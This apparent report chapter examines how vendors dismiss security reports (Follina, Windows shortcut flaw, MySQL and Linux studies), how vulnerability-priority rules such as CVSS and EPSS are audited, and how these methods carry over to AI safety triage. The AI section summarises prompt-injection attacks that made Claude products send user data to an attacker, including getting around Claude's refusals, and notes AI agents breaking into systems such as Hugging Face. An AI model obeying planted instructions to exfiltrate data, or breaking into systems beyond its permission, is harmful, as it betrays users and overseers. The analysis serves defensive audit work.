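Outside researchers send reports through a vendor's own form or through a service such as HackerOne that handles them for the vendor. A reviewer tries to confirm the problem and decides whether it is a *vulnerability*, a mistake in the software that lets someone violate its security policy. A vulnerability usually gets a prompt fix, a public advisory and a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Other reports are treated as ordinary bugs or closed.

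Many reported bugs are real but give an attacker nothing new. Microsoft's *Application crash reported as security vulnerability* (2017) sets out the usual questions of who the attacker is, who the victim is, and what privileges the attacker has gained. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2013) describes a bug that let anyone force a reboot by putting a certain file in a certain folder. Microsoft promised to fix it but didn't class it as a vulnerability, because only administrators could write to that folder, and they can already do far worse.

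Vendors define their closing labels differently, but the common ones mean roughly this:

| Label | What the vendor is claiming | What would show it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not a security issue | The behavior gives an attacker nothing new | Someone uses it to gain access or steal data |
| Won't fix, or below the bar for servicing | The problem is too minor for a security update | It does more harm than the vendor expected |
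| Out of scope | This reporting program doesn't cover the problem | It is serious and no other team dealt with it |
| Not reproducible | The reviewer couldn't make it happen | Someone else can |
| Already known | The vendor had found it before the report came in | The vendor never fixed it |

Many security reports deserve to be closed. Microsoft's *Dubious security vulnerability* (2025) describes a report that a program crashed when run incorrectly. After Microsoft rejected it, the finder made that program the default for opening text files, so that it would crash whenever anyone double-clicked one, and asked for the bounty again. Reviewers who read many reports like this may start to skim, and can then easily dismiss a real vulnerability.

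Reviewers also have to decide what to do when nobody can prove whether a reported flaw is exploitable. Microsoft's *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019) describes a report whose demonstration worked only for administrators. Engineers studied the code and found no way for anyone else to carry out the attack. They weren't confident that none existed, so they fixed the bug, though a vendor that demanded proof would have closed the report.

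### Bugs that developers took for ordinary ones

In November 2003, attackers broke into the servers of Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. A patch for the bug they used had been available for eight weeks, but few people had installed it because nobody had classified the bug as a security problem.

Arnold, Abbott and colleagues (2009) measured how often this happens in *Security impact ratings considered harmful*. They took all 218 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that were added to the CVE list between 2006 and 2008. For each one, they compared the date developers published the patch with the date of the CVE number, and called the gap the *impact delay*. Requesting a number normally takes less than a business day, so they counted only gaps of more than two weeks.

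*Mining Bug Databases for Unidentified Software Vulnerabilities* (Wijayasekara, Manic and colleagues, 2012) extended the count to April 2011 and added MySQL, a database program. The paper calls these bugs *hidden impact vulnerabilities*.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Recognized more than 2 weeks late | Recognized more than 8 weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 2006–2008 | 218 | 56 (26%) | 31 (14%) |
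| Linux kernel | 2009–April 2011 | 185 | 73 (39%) | 29 (16%) |
| MySQL | 2006–2008 | 37 | 22 (59%) | 17 (46%) |
| MySQL | 2009–April 2011 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 16 (55%) |

Over the whole period, the share recognized late was 32% for Linux and 62% for MySQL. Wijayasekara and colleagues emphasize that the problem was growing, but the Linux increase came entirely from bugs recognized four to eight weeks late. The number of these bugs rose from 7 to 26, while the number with longer delays fell slightly.

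These percentages resemble a miss rate because the denominator is real vulnerabilities, but the developers had already fixed the bugs in the main code. Their mistake was failing to label them as security problems, since the companies that distribute Linux used that label to decide which fixes to send out. Arnold and colleagues checked 24 of the slowest cases that affected Red Hat, one of the largest distributors, and found that it supplied every fix only after someone had discovered the security consequences.

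The percentages also leave out vulnerabilities that nobody recognized. Arnold and colleagues looked for some by reading old patches for one version of the kernel, searching for dangerous bugs that had no CVE number. Within a few hours they found one that could give any user full control of the machine, and they wrote a working attack in a few more hours. The patch had been public for more than ten months, and one version of Fedora, another Linux distribution, had reached the end of its life without receiving it.

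### An elusion sample of MySQL bug reports

Finding one unrecognized vulnerability in an afternoon shows that such vulnerabilities exist, but not how many there are. Wright, Larsen and McQueen (2013), in *Estimating Software Vulnerabilities*, came much closer to estimating the number by using what amounts to a stratified elusion sample. They started with 30,728 public bug reports about the MySQL server, for which the official lists showed only 76 vulnerabilities. They scored each report based on words such as "corruption" and "exploit", divided the reports into four groups by score, and examined 271 of them in detail.

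| Keyword score | Reports | Examined | Vulnerabilities found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 26,476 | 160 | 1 | 165 |
| 1 to 100 | 2,614 | 46 | 4 | 227 |
| 101 to 400 | 1,628 | 55 | 5 | 148 |
| More than 400 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 30,728 | 271 | 12 | 543 |

(The last column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) If the 76 published vulnerabilities are the ones that triage caught, the two error rates come out as

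$$\text{false omission rate} \approx \frac{543}{30{,}728} \approx 1.8\%, \qquad \text{miss rate} \approx \frac{543}{543 + 76} \approx 88\%$$

MySQL's developers apparently failed to recognize most of the vulnerabilities reported to them, even though about 98% of the bugs they treated as ordinary were not vulnerabilities.

Wright and colleagues give a 95% range of 499 to 587 missed vulnerabilities, which is far too narrow because their simulation treated the rates found in the sample as exact. A single report in the lowest-scoring group accounts for 165 of the estimated 543, and if that report had been harmless, the estimate would have been 377. The usual formula for a stratified sample gives a range of very roughly 140 to 950. The miss rate would then be between 65% and 93%, so the main finding still holds.

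The judgments behind the 12 are also open to question. Two researchers made them, with one doing most of the work, and neither was an expert in database vulnerabilities. They judged whether an attack was likely to be possible without building one. But they were strict in other ways. They excluded bugs that could only crash the server, and they counted as harmless the 47 of the 271 bugs that they couldn't reproduce, including 6 of the 10 with the highest scores. Leaving those 47 out of the sample would raise the estimate to about 710. The MySQL database also contained 4,480 reports that the public couldn't see. If some of those were vulnerabilities that the developers had recognized but never published, the 88% figure understates how well triage worked.

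Although the keyword score was a crude filter, the 14% of reports that scored above zero contained an estimated 70% of the missed vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Identification and Classification Via Text Mining Bug Databases* (Wijayasekara, Manic and McQueen, 2014) proposed automating this kind of search.

A search should cover the comments on each report as well as its original text. *Early Detection of Security-Relevant Bug Reports using Machine Learning* (2021) describes reports that carried no security label until another contributor pointed out the danger. In one case, the warning came four days later, in the seventh comment. Similarly, a tester might file a vague note about an AI safety concern, and a colleague might explain in a reply why it matters.

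### Follina

The flaw now called Follina is a fairly clear case of Microsoft wrongly closing a security report. Follina let a malicious Word document run an attacker's code through the Microsoft Support Diagnostic Tool, a Windows program that collects information for support staff.

A member of a research team called Shadow Chaser Group apparently reported Follina, a Microsoft Office vulnerability, to Microsoft on April 12, 2022. According to Cluley (2022), in *Follina. Unpatched Microsoft Office zero-day vulnerability exploited in the wild*, the report followed the discovery of Word documents that posed as interview invitations from Sputnik, a Russian news agency. Microsoft closed the report nine days later. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Confirms Exploitation of 'Follina' Zero-Day Vulnerability* quotes Microsoft's verdict as "not a security related issue".

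Microsoft dismissed the report because the diagnostic tool requires a password, according to BetaNews' *Why has Microsoft still not fixed a weeks-old, actively exploited vulnerability* (2022), which relied on a tweet about the exchange. It is common to dismiss a report because a safeguard seems to cover the problem already. But the researcher had told Microsoft that attackers were using the flaw, which was a good reason to doubt that the password stopped them. If this account is complete, the evidence Microsoft had at the time did not justify the dismissal.

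In late May, another researcher found a malicious document that used the flaw, and security experts began publishing analyses of it. Microsoft (2022) issued a CVE number on May 30 and a fix on June 14. By then Microsoft had reported active attacks, according to *Microsoft Releases Workaround Guidance for MSDT "Follina" Vulnerability* (2022), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Microsoft's guidance gives the dates of the CVE number and the fix but doesn't mention the report Microsoft closed in April. An auditor who relied on the guidance would conclude that the company took about two weeks to fix Follina, but the fix came nine weeks after the first report. The acknowledgments in Microsoft's separate advisory, which GCVE reproduces, credit the Shadow Chaser researcher, so an auditor could trace the case back from there.

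Follina also led Microsoft to reconsider an earlier decision. In December 2019, Imre Rad had reported a different flaw in the same diagnostic tool, later nicknamed DogWalk. Microsoft decided it was not a security issue. In a reply reprinted in AskWoody's *0Patch fixed another Microsoft's 'none issue', DogWalk*, the company argued that the attack crossed no security boundary and did nothing the user couldn't already do. Rad then published the details.

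After Follina, another researcher drew attention to DogWalk again. Sophos' *Microsoft squares away 121-CVE Patch Tuesday for August* reports that Microsoft told Rad on August 4, 2022, that DogWalk was a security issue after all. Attackers were already exploiting it when Microsoft released the patch that month. Tenable's *Microsoft's August 2022 Patch Tuesday Addresses 118 CVEs (CVE-2022-34713)* (2022) attributes the patch to the renewed interest in the tool.

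Microsoft left the DogWalk report closed for more than two years and reopened it only after the vulnerability drew publicity. An auditor can reopen closed reports without waiting for that. When one dismissal turns out to be wrong, the quickest way to find others is probably to reopen every closed report about the same component, especially those closed for a similar reason.

### The Windows shortcut flaw

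It is much harder to say whether Microsoft was wrong about a flaw in how Windows displays shortcuts, the small files that open a program or document. An attacker can disguise a shortcut as a PDF and have it run a malicious command. Peter Girnus and Aliakbar Zahravi of the security company Trend Micro found nearly a thousand malicious shortcuts, some used in attacks as early as 2017. The attackers had hidden the commands even from users who checked the files' properties.

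Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives the timeline for a flaw that the initiative, Trend Micro's program for handling vulnerability reports, reported to Microsoft on September 20, 2024, as ZDI-CAN-25373. A week later, Microsoft decided the flaw didn't meet its bar for servicing. The initiative sent more information in November, and Microsoft agreed to look at it, but said on March 3, 2025, that its assessment would not change. Trend Micro disclosed the flaw publicly two weeks later.

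Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Won't Fix This Bad Zero Day (Despite Wide Abuse)* (2025) quotes Girnus and Zahravi saying that Microsoft had rated the flaw low in severity. Microsoft told SecurityWeek that users don't typically inspect a file's properties and that its antivirus software could recognize the technique. The company was considering a change in a later version of Windows.

In late October 2025, another security company reported that a hacking group linked to China had used such shortcuts against Hungarian and Belgian diplomats. Microsoft responded in a notice that it still did not consider the flaw a vulnerability, because the user has to open the file and Windows warns that files of this type are untrusted.

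0patch's *Microsoft Silently Patched CVE-2025-9491* (2025) candidly shows how reasonable people can close a report like this. 0patch writes its own patches for Windows flaws, and its staff initially agreed with Microsoft. They thought the malicious command was merely out of view and that a suspicious user could scroll to it. They still agreed after reading Microsoft's notice. When they looked again, they realized that the properties window showed only the first 260 characters of a command that could be tens of thousands of characters long, so users could not see all of it by scrolling.

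The original report had not changed. 0patch's staff had misunderstood it for months, and their conclusion was reasonable given that misunderstanding. A second reviewer who reads only the first reviewer's summary is likely to repeat this kind of error. It would help if reviewers described the problem as they understood it and asked the person who reported it whether the description was correct.

Microsoft maintained that the flaw was not a vulnerability, but it changed the properties window to show the whole command. 0patch first dated the change to November 2025, then corrected this to a gradual rollout that began in June. A note in the official CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), places the change in a new version of Windows 11 and the October updates. An auditor who recorded only Microsoft's label would list the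 flaw as never addressed.

Experts still disagree about how serious the flaw was. In the CVE record, the Zero Day Initiative scores it 7.0 out of 10 (high), while CISA scores it 3.3 (low). Even 0patch doubts that the new display protects many people, since a user cautious enough to read the full command probably wouldn't have opened the file.

That is a decent argument for Microsoft's original decision. Nearly a thousand malicious files show that attackers thought the trick was worth using, but not how many victims it fooled. Measuring that would require knowing how many victims checked the shortcut's properties first. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Says New Windows LNK Spoofing Techniques Do Not Qualify* reports that Microsoft kept to its reasoning when the researcher Beukema later submitted one of four new ways to make shortcuts misleading. The company declined to call it a vulnerability because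 the attacker must still trick someone into running a malicious file.

### Reports about AI products

AI companies can also close a security report on the grounds that the problem lies in how the model behaves. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes reporting to Anthropic on October 25, 2025, that a malicious document could trick Claude into sending a user's private data, including past conversations, to an attacker. Anthropic's reporting program closed the ticket an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", on the grounds that this was a model safety issue.

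Rehberger disagreed because an attacker was deliberately exploiting not only the model's behavior but also a default network setting that allowed the data out. He published his findings, and on October 30 Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and that his should not have been closed, blaming a "process hiccup".

Anthropic's documentation had already warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. The company had also responded well in May 2025, when Rehberger reported a different way to steal data through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Anthropic quickly rated that report high in severity and reported a fix 11 days later. Both reports involved similar harm, so the October ticket probably failed because of how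 someone categorized it, not because Anthropic didn't care about stolen data.

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same weakness affected Cowork, a newer Anthropic product, and said that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed it. Anthropic described Cowork as a research preview with unique risks and told users to look out for suspicious actions. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that Cowork limited its internet access to a list of approved sites to prevent this kind of theft, but the list included Anthropic's own service, which the attack used. If PromptArmor is right, Anthropic first rejected Rehberger's report and then postponed the fix without setting a date, which is still a dismissal.

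A company may refuse to pay for a report without dismissing it, so an auditor who counts unpaid reports as dismissed may misclassify some. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack that got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw internally, and has since fixed it.

In a September 2026 New York Times article, independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI staff's internal communications, as well as other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI initially disregarded them when they contacted it, according to the version of the article in Business Standard.

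OpenAI replied to the article that it takes every report seriously. An outsider can't test that claim or the researchers' complaint without knowing when each report arrived, what OpenAI replied, and when it fixed the bug. "Disregarded" could mean that someone read the report and rejected it, or that it went unread for two weeks. These were also ordinary security flaws at an AI company, so reviewers could have judged them without deciding how a model ought to behave.

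### What carries over to AI safety concerns

The percentages from Linux and MySQL can't be applied to AI developers, because they were measured on two pieces of software more than a decade ago and nobody knows whether AI developers recognize real problems more or less reliably. The methods are more useful, since a developer could measure its own impact delay by recording when someone first raised each concern and when the company accepted that it was real. It could also keep closing reasons separate, because asking whether anyone else dealt with a concern helps check "out of scope" but not "not a security issue".

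Problems are usually harder to reproduce in AI models than in other software because the models' behavior varies. Even in software, Wright and colleagues failed to reproduce 17% of the MySQL bugs they examined, although they could rebuild old versions from stored source code. Rehberger's attack on Claude worked the first time he tried it, then failed for a long while because Claude treated the instructions as suspicious. He eventually found a way around the refusals, but a reviewer who tested the attack before then might reasonably have concluded that Claude was safe. When an AI developer closes a report as "not reproducible", it should record in the log how many times someone tried to reproduce the problem.

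Software auditors can also settle a dispute by building a working attack. Nobody had treated the kernel bug that Arnold and colleagues found as a security problem, but once they could use it to take over a machine, there was little left to dispute. Reviewers of a flattering chatbot have no equivalent test, and can agree on exactly what the model said while still disagreeing about whether it harmed anyone. Software auditors sometimes face the same difficulty when an attack depends on what a person does, as with the shortcut flaw.

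Attackers in effect audit closed software reports, because they profit from finding the vendor's mistakes. They also do this for some AI concerns, such as ways to steal data or get around safeguards. But nobody makes money by proving that a model exaggerates its own success or encourages a user's delusions, so mistaken dismissals of those concerns may stay hidden for longer, and a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence that the dismissal was right.

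Arnold and colleagues concluded that vendors should stop relying on severity ratings and deliver every bug fix promptly, using technology that can update a computer without restarting it. If a fix is easy enough to deliver, nobody has to guess whether the bug is dangerous. That advice won't work for most concerns about model behavior, because correcting one behavior may require more training, which can make others worse. It works much better for concerns about the test setup. Closing an unintended route to the internet takes little work compared with arguing about whether a model would ever use it, so a developer could fix every reported gap in its sandboxes without rating them first.

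## Testing vulnerability priority rules against later attacks

Organizations that run software can't install every security fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, where the median share of open vulnerabilities fixed in a month was 15.5%. Companies therefore need a rule for what to fix first, and a common one is to fix whatever scores 7 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 severity scale.

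That rule dismisses every vulnerability scoring below 7, and attackers later reveal which dismissals were mistakes. The rule is much easier to audit than an AI developer's triage because security companies' sensors record attacks on low-scoring vulnerabilities as well as high-scoring ones.

### Coverage and efficiency

Security researchers have their own names for the standard measures. *Coverage* is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selected, or one minus the miss rate. *Efficiency*, or precision, is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. *Effort* is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selected.

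*Introducing EPSS v4* (Empirical Security, March 2025) reports how the 7-or-higher rule performed on about 239,000 vulnerabilities with a CVSS score. The rule selected 50.7% of them, including 74.6% of those that attackers exploited over the next 30 days. However, attackers exploited only about 6% of the selected vulnerabilities in that period (the rule's efficiency).

These figures imply that the rule dismissed about 118,000 vulnerabilities and that attackers exploited roughly 2,500 of them within a month. The false omission rate was therefore about 2% and the miss rate about 25%, very close to those of the invented developer with 900 dismissed concerns.

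CVSS rates technical severity and isn't designed to predict attacks. Empirical Security develops a free alternative, the *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS), which estimates the probability that each vulnerability will be attacked in the next 30 days. The model is trained on past attacks and uses information such as the vendor, the vulnerability's age and whether anyone has published working attack code. Version 4 reached about the same coverage as the CVSS rule while selecting only 6% of vulnerabilities, with an efficiency of 47%.

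### CVSS and EPSS at equal effort

A team with fixed staffing will care more about how many exploited vulnerabilities each rule catches for the same amount of work. Jacobs and colleagues let each rule select about 15% of published vulnerabilities, or 28,000, and checked the selections against attacks in December 2022. A CVSS cutoff of 9.1 covered 33.5% of the exploited vulnerabilities, while version 3 of EPSS covered 90.4%.

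The two results aren't perfectly comparable because they imply different totals of exploited vulnerabilities, about 5,100 for CVSS and about 7,500 for EPSS. The difference may arise because many older vulnerabilities had no current CVSS score. CVSS would look even worse if measured against the larger total.

Jacobs and colleagues also built the model they were testing. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a newer, independent test using version 4 of the model in *Ties at the Top* (2026). They took 38,368 vulnerabilities published between mid-March and December 2025 and reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They then selected the top 5% under each rule, or 1,919 vulnerabilities. A selection counted as correct if the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerability to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days. CISA added 40 of the 38,368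 in that time.

$$\text{CVSS: coverage} = \frac{5}{40} = 12.5\%, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{5}{1{,}919} \approx 0.3\%$$

$$\text{EPSS: coverage} = \frac{16}{40} = 40\%, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{16}{1{,}919} \approx 0.8\%$$

EPSS's efficiency was below 1%, but that was eight times better than choosing at random, because only about 1 in 1,000 of these vulnerabilities ended up in the catalog. Of the 40, EPSS caught 14 that CVSS missed, and CVSS caught 3 that EPSS missed. If the rules were equally good and the cases independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

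EPSS's coverage was far below the earlier 90%, probably because this test was harder. Each rule could select only a third as large a share of the vulnerabilities, and every vulnerability was new. Jacobs and colleagues counted attacks on vulnerabilities of any age, and attacks are easier to predict on older vulnerabilities that attackers already favor. In the newer test, 21 of the 40 were selected by neither rule.

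For vulnerabilities published in the first quarter of 2026, the order reversed, with CVSS catching 4 of 11 and EPSS catching 3. That result depends on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. CVSS scores have only one decimal place, and 1,434 vulnerabilities were tied at 9.8 when only 589 places were available. The oldest were selected first, and the places ran out partway through February 11. This excluded a vulnerability with the same score that was published on March 11 and later appeared in CISA's catalog. With different tie-breaking, CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5. In the 2025 group it could have caught at most 9, so EPSS's lead there doesn't depend on how ties were broken.

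EPSS version 5 came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it scored 0.633 out of 1 on a test of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4. The company didn't report what share of exploited vulnerabilities each version catches at a fixed level of effort, so it's unclear how much version 5 lowers the miss rate for a team that can't do more work.

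### Where the record of attacks comes from

A miss rate of this kind is only as reliable as the list of attacks used to calculate it. For version 3 of EPSS, four organizations supplied records from devices that monitor network traffic or imitate vulnerable machines. These devices mostly detect attacks that someone has already described, and they detect attacks over a network better than attacks on medical or industrial equipment. They also count failed attempts, even those against machines that don't have the vulnerability.

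Version 4 added records of malware and of attacks on individual computers. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the organization that publishes EPSS doesn't share the underlying data, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out.

CISA's catalog is public but much smaller. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, which is less than 1% of all published vulnerabilities. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used or tried to use the vulnerability in an attack, and a clear remedy. The catalog can therefore omit a vulnerability that attackers are using if it has no clear remedy.

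The catalog also focuses on systems that matter to the US government and critical infrastructure. Staff update it by hand, usually on working days, so an entry can lag by two or three days, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The security company VulnCheck keeps a separate list.

Jacobs and colleagues found that CISA's catalog contained only 5.9% of the nearly 8,000 vulnerabilities for which the sensors detected attacks in December 2022. The catalog's narrower scope explains some of the gap. Differences in how an attack is defined explain less, since CISA also counts failed attempts.

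If a dismissed vulnerability was later exploited but is missing from the list, an auditor will wrongly record the dismissal as correct. If investigators pay more attention to high-scoring vulnerabilities, this verification bias will make the rule look better than it is.

### Estimating how much a list leaves out

*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), published by NIST, proposes a way to estimate how many entries such a list should have. The method uses a vulnerability's past EPSS scores to calculate the probability, called LEV, that attackers have exploited it at some point.

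The calculation divides the vulnerability's history into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score at the start of each. If the score is 5%, the chance that the vulnerability got through that window without an attack is 95%. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability that it has never come under attack, and subtracting that from 1 gives the LEV:

$$\text{LEV} \ge 1 - \prod_{i} \left(1 - p_i \times \frac{d_i}{30}\right)$$

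Here $p_i$ is the EPSS score at the start of window $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of days in the window, which is 30 for all but the last. Mell and Spring give the example of a WordPress plugin vulnerability whose score never rose above 16% over 20 windows but whose LEV was 70%.

Adding up the LEVs of every vulnerability within a list's scope gives the minimum number of entries the list should contain. For the 66,125 vulnerabilities published since March 2023, the total was 1,006, or 1.5%. The same calculation for all 273,979 vulnerabilities gave 14.6%, though many of those lack scores for much of their history.

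The method is better at estimating how many vulnerabilities a list omits than at identifying which ones. Several hundred vulnerabilities had an LEV of almost 1, and many of these weren't on the lists that Mell and Spring checked. But when they selected every vulnerability with an LEV above 0.1, the selection still included less than 60% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog. Because so many vulnerabilities each have a tiny chance of being attacked, they account for a lot of the actual attacks.

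If attackers return to vulnerabilities they have already used, the LEV can be too low or too high. Mell and Spring think attackers tend to do this, and they call the LEV a lower bound because they reason that EPSS, which ignores past attacks, scores those vulnerabilities too low. But suppose EPSS gives each of 100 vulnerabilities a 5% chance of an attack every month, and attackers use the same 5 every month and ignore the other 95. The scores are right on average, but only 5 vulnerabilities are ever attacked. After 20 months, the LEV formula would give an estimate of 64 attacked vulnerabilities.

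Attackers do seem to target the same vulnerabilities repeatedly. The sensors behind EPSS detected attacks on 12,243 vulnerabilities between July 2016 and December 2022, including nearly 8,000 in the final month. Mell and Spring list six possible sources of error, one of which is a mistaken assumption of independence, and they concede that the margin of error is unknown. Until someone tests the method against a full record of attacks, an auditor should treat a high LEV as a reason to look for evidence of an attack, and the total as a rough guess.

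### Scoring a developer's own triage rule

An AI developer can test its triage in the same way if it has scored its concerns. Suppose the invented developer gave each of its 1,000 concerns a severity score from 0 to 10 and escalated the 100 that scored 7 or more. It knows that 60 of those were real. The auditor randomly sampled 300 of the other 900 and found 6 real problems, each of which represents 3 of the 900. Of those 6, 3 had scored between 5 and 7, 2 between 3 and 5, and 1 below 3.

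The developer can now work out what would have happened under other thresholds:

| Escalate at or above | Concerns investigated | Real problems missed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 54 | 31% | 80% |
| 7 (the old rule) | 100 | 18 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 220 | 9 | 88% | 31% |
| 3 | 500 | 3 | 96% | 15% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 8% |

F5 Labs, which supplies attack data for EPSS, describes plotting both kinds of error for every possible threshold. If this developer plots misses against investigations, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 would take 120 more investigations and catch 9 more problems, or about 13 investigations per problem. Lowering it from 5 to 3 would take about 47 per problem, and investigating everything else would take about 167 per problem.

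The best threshold depends on how much work avoiding one miss is worth. If the developer would accept 30 investigations to avoid one miss, it should choose a threshold of 5. It should also record that it is accepting a miss rate of about 12%, so that anyone who thinks this is too high can object before the next release. These figures are rough because the 9 problems between thresholds 5 and 7 are an estimate from 3 sampled concerns, and the true number could plausibly be from 3 to a little over 20.

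In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. Under the order, priority depends on whether the system is exposed, whether the vulnerability is in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. In some cases, agencies must also check for break-ins that happened before the fix, which will show them some of the harm done by waiting.

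A developer that tests its priority rule against later attacks should use the scores that were available when it made each decision. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a vulnerability that had a CVSS score of 9.9 a week after publication, high enough for selection. Three weeks later, a different organization's score of 8.8 took precedence and put it below the cutoff. CISA added the vulnerability to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026. An auditor who looked only at the latest score would get the earlier decision wrong.

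Ties could be a bigger problem for AI developers than for security teams, because many developers rate concerns only as low, medium or high. If 250 concerns are rated "high" and the staff have time to investigate 100, someone has to use something other than the rating to pick the 100, and the log should record how they did it.

The threshold also needs rechecking whenever the scoring changes. Empirical Security's blog post *EPSS* reports that the same cutoff required a different amount of work after EPSS moved from version 3 to version 4. The same could happen to a developer that replaces the AI model it uses to rate concerns.

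### What is missing for AI

Martinuz and Ceravolo could compare two rules without help from any software company because every published vulnerability has a CVE number, which anyone can use to look up an old score and check for later attacks. AI concerns have no equivalent identifier. Most never become public, and incident reports seldom include a reference to an earlier concern about the same problem, so an outsider has to match incidents to concerns by judgment, as with old system cards.

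AI developers also have no common severity scale, so one developer's "high" can't be compared with another's. Having a common scale doesn't guarantee agreement, as the conflicting CVSS scores for the Windows shortcut flaw showed. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored CVSS scores from outside the US government's vulnerability database, the rule caught 1 of the 40 exploited vulnerabilities instead of 5.

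The shortage of cases may be the hardest problem to fix. CISA later listed only 40 of 38,368 vulnerabilities, and the 11 from early 2026 were too few to show which rule was better. Even if an auditor could match all 19 cases OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026 to earlier concerns, and a triage rule would have escalated 10 of them, the rule's true coverage could be anywhere from about 29% to 76%.

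Public databases of AI incidents hold many more cases and are useful for finding incidents to trace back. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that anyone can submit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from the news. Because both rely heavily on press coverage, they will tend to miss harms that happen in private conversations or inside a company's test environment. They also don't show which incidents followed a dismissed concern, because developers rarely publish their dismissals.

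A shared list for AI could use the first two of CISA's conditions, a unique number and reliable evidence that the problem occurred. It shouldn't use the third, a clear remedy, which CISA requires because it wants agencies to act on every entry. Many problems with a model's behavior have no clear remedy, and leaving them off the list would make the triage rules that dismissed them look better than they were.

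## Who should run the audit and what it should publish

Sampling dismissed concerns, tracing incidents back and rescanning old tests all work best with the developer's own files. The developer has the full concern log, the old model versions and access to the people who made the decisions. But it also has the most to lose if the audit finds a high miss rate, so the people with the best access are rarely the most independent.

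### Internal, contracted and public auditors

An internal team can start an audit the same day. Anthropic published its account of three break-ins by Claude models on July 30, 2026, nine days after the OpenAI disclosure that prompted its search. The company partly blames haste for missing a fourth incident and for its first diagnosis, which it later revised. Outsiders can't tell whether its staff also preferred the milder explanation.

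An outside evaluator under contract had no part in the original decisions, but it sees only what the contract allows and may want the developer to hire it again. A public body with legal powers can investigate without being invited. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can compel companies to hand over records. But its final reports often take one to two years, and in that time an AI developer may have replaced its model several times. The closest equivalent for AI is probably the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, though its job is to enforce the AI Act, not to investigate accidents.

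| Auditor | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Full log, old models, staff | Weak, because it reports to the company it is judging | Days to weeks |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, because it needs the company's cooperation | Weeks to months |
| Public body with legal powers | Broad, if it knows what to ask for | Strong | Often a year or more |

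For a routine audit, sharing the work between the company's staff and an outside evaluator is probably better than leaving it all to one of them. The evaluator could draw the random sample from the full log, so that the company can't steer it toward easy cases. The company's staff could then do most of the investigations, and the evaluator could repeat some of them.

The evaluator should mostly repeat investigations in which staff found no problem, because wrongly clearing a concern lowers the estimated miss rate. Suppose staff recheck 300 concerns, find 6 real problems and clear the other 294. If the evaluator repeats 30 of those 294 and agrees every time, staff could still have wrongly cleared up to 10%, or about 29 concerns, by the rule of three. Thirty repeats would be enough to expose a team that was whitewashing its results, but not to confirm the estimated miss rate.

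### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wants those researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. It also wants them to examine whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests narrower investigations first to establish the basic facts.

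OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research much less than that. Greenblatt and two METR researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in total, because the company invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. They couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and withdrawn it from its own researchers too.

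For an audit of dismissed concerns, the restricted scope was a more serious limit than the short visit. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes among the topics out of scope. The reviewers could therefore explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let the June 27 run continue.

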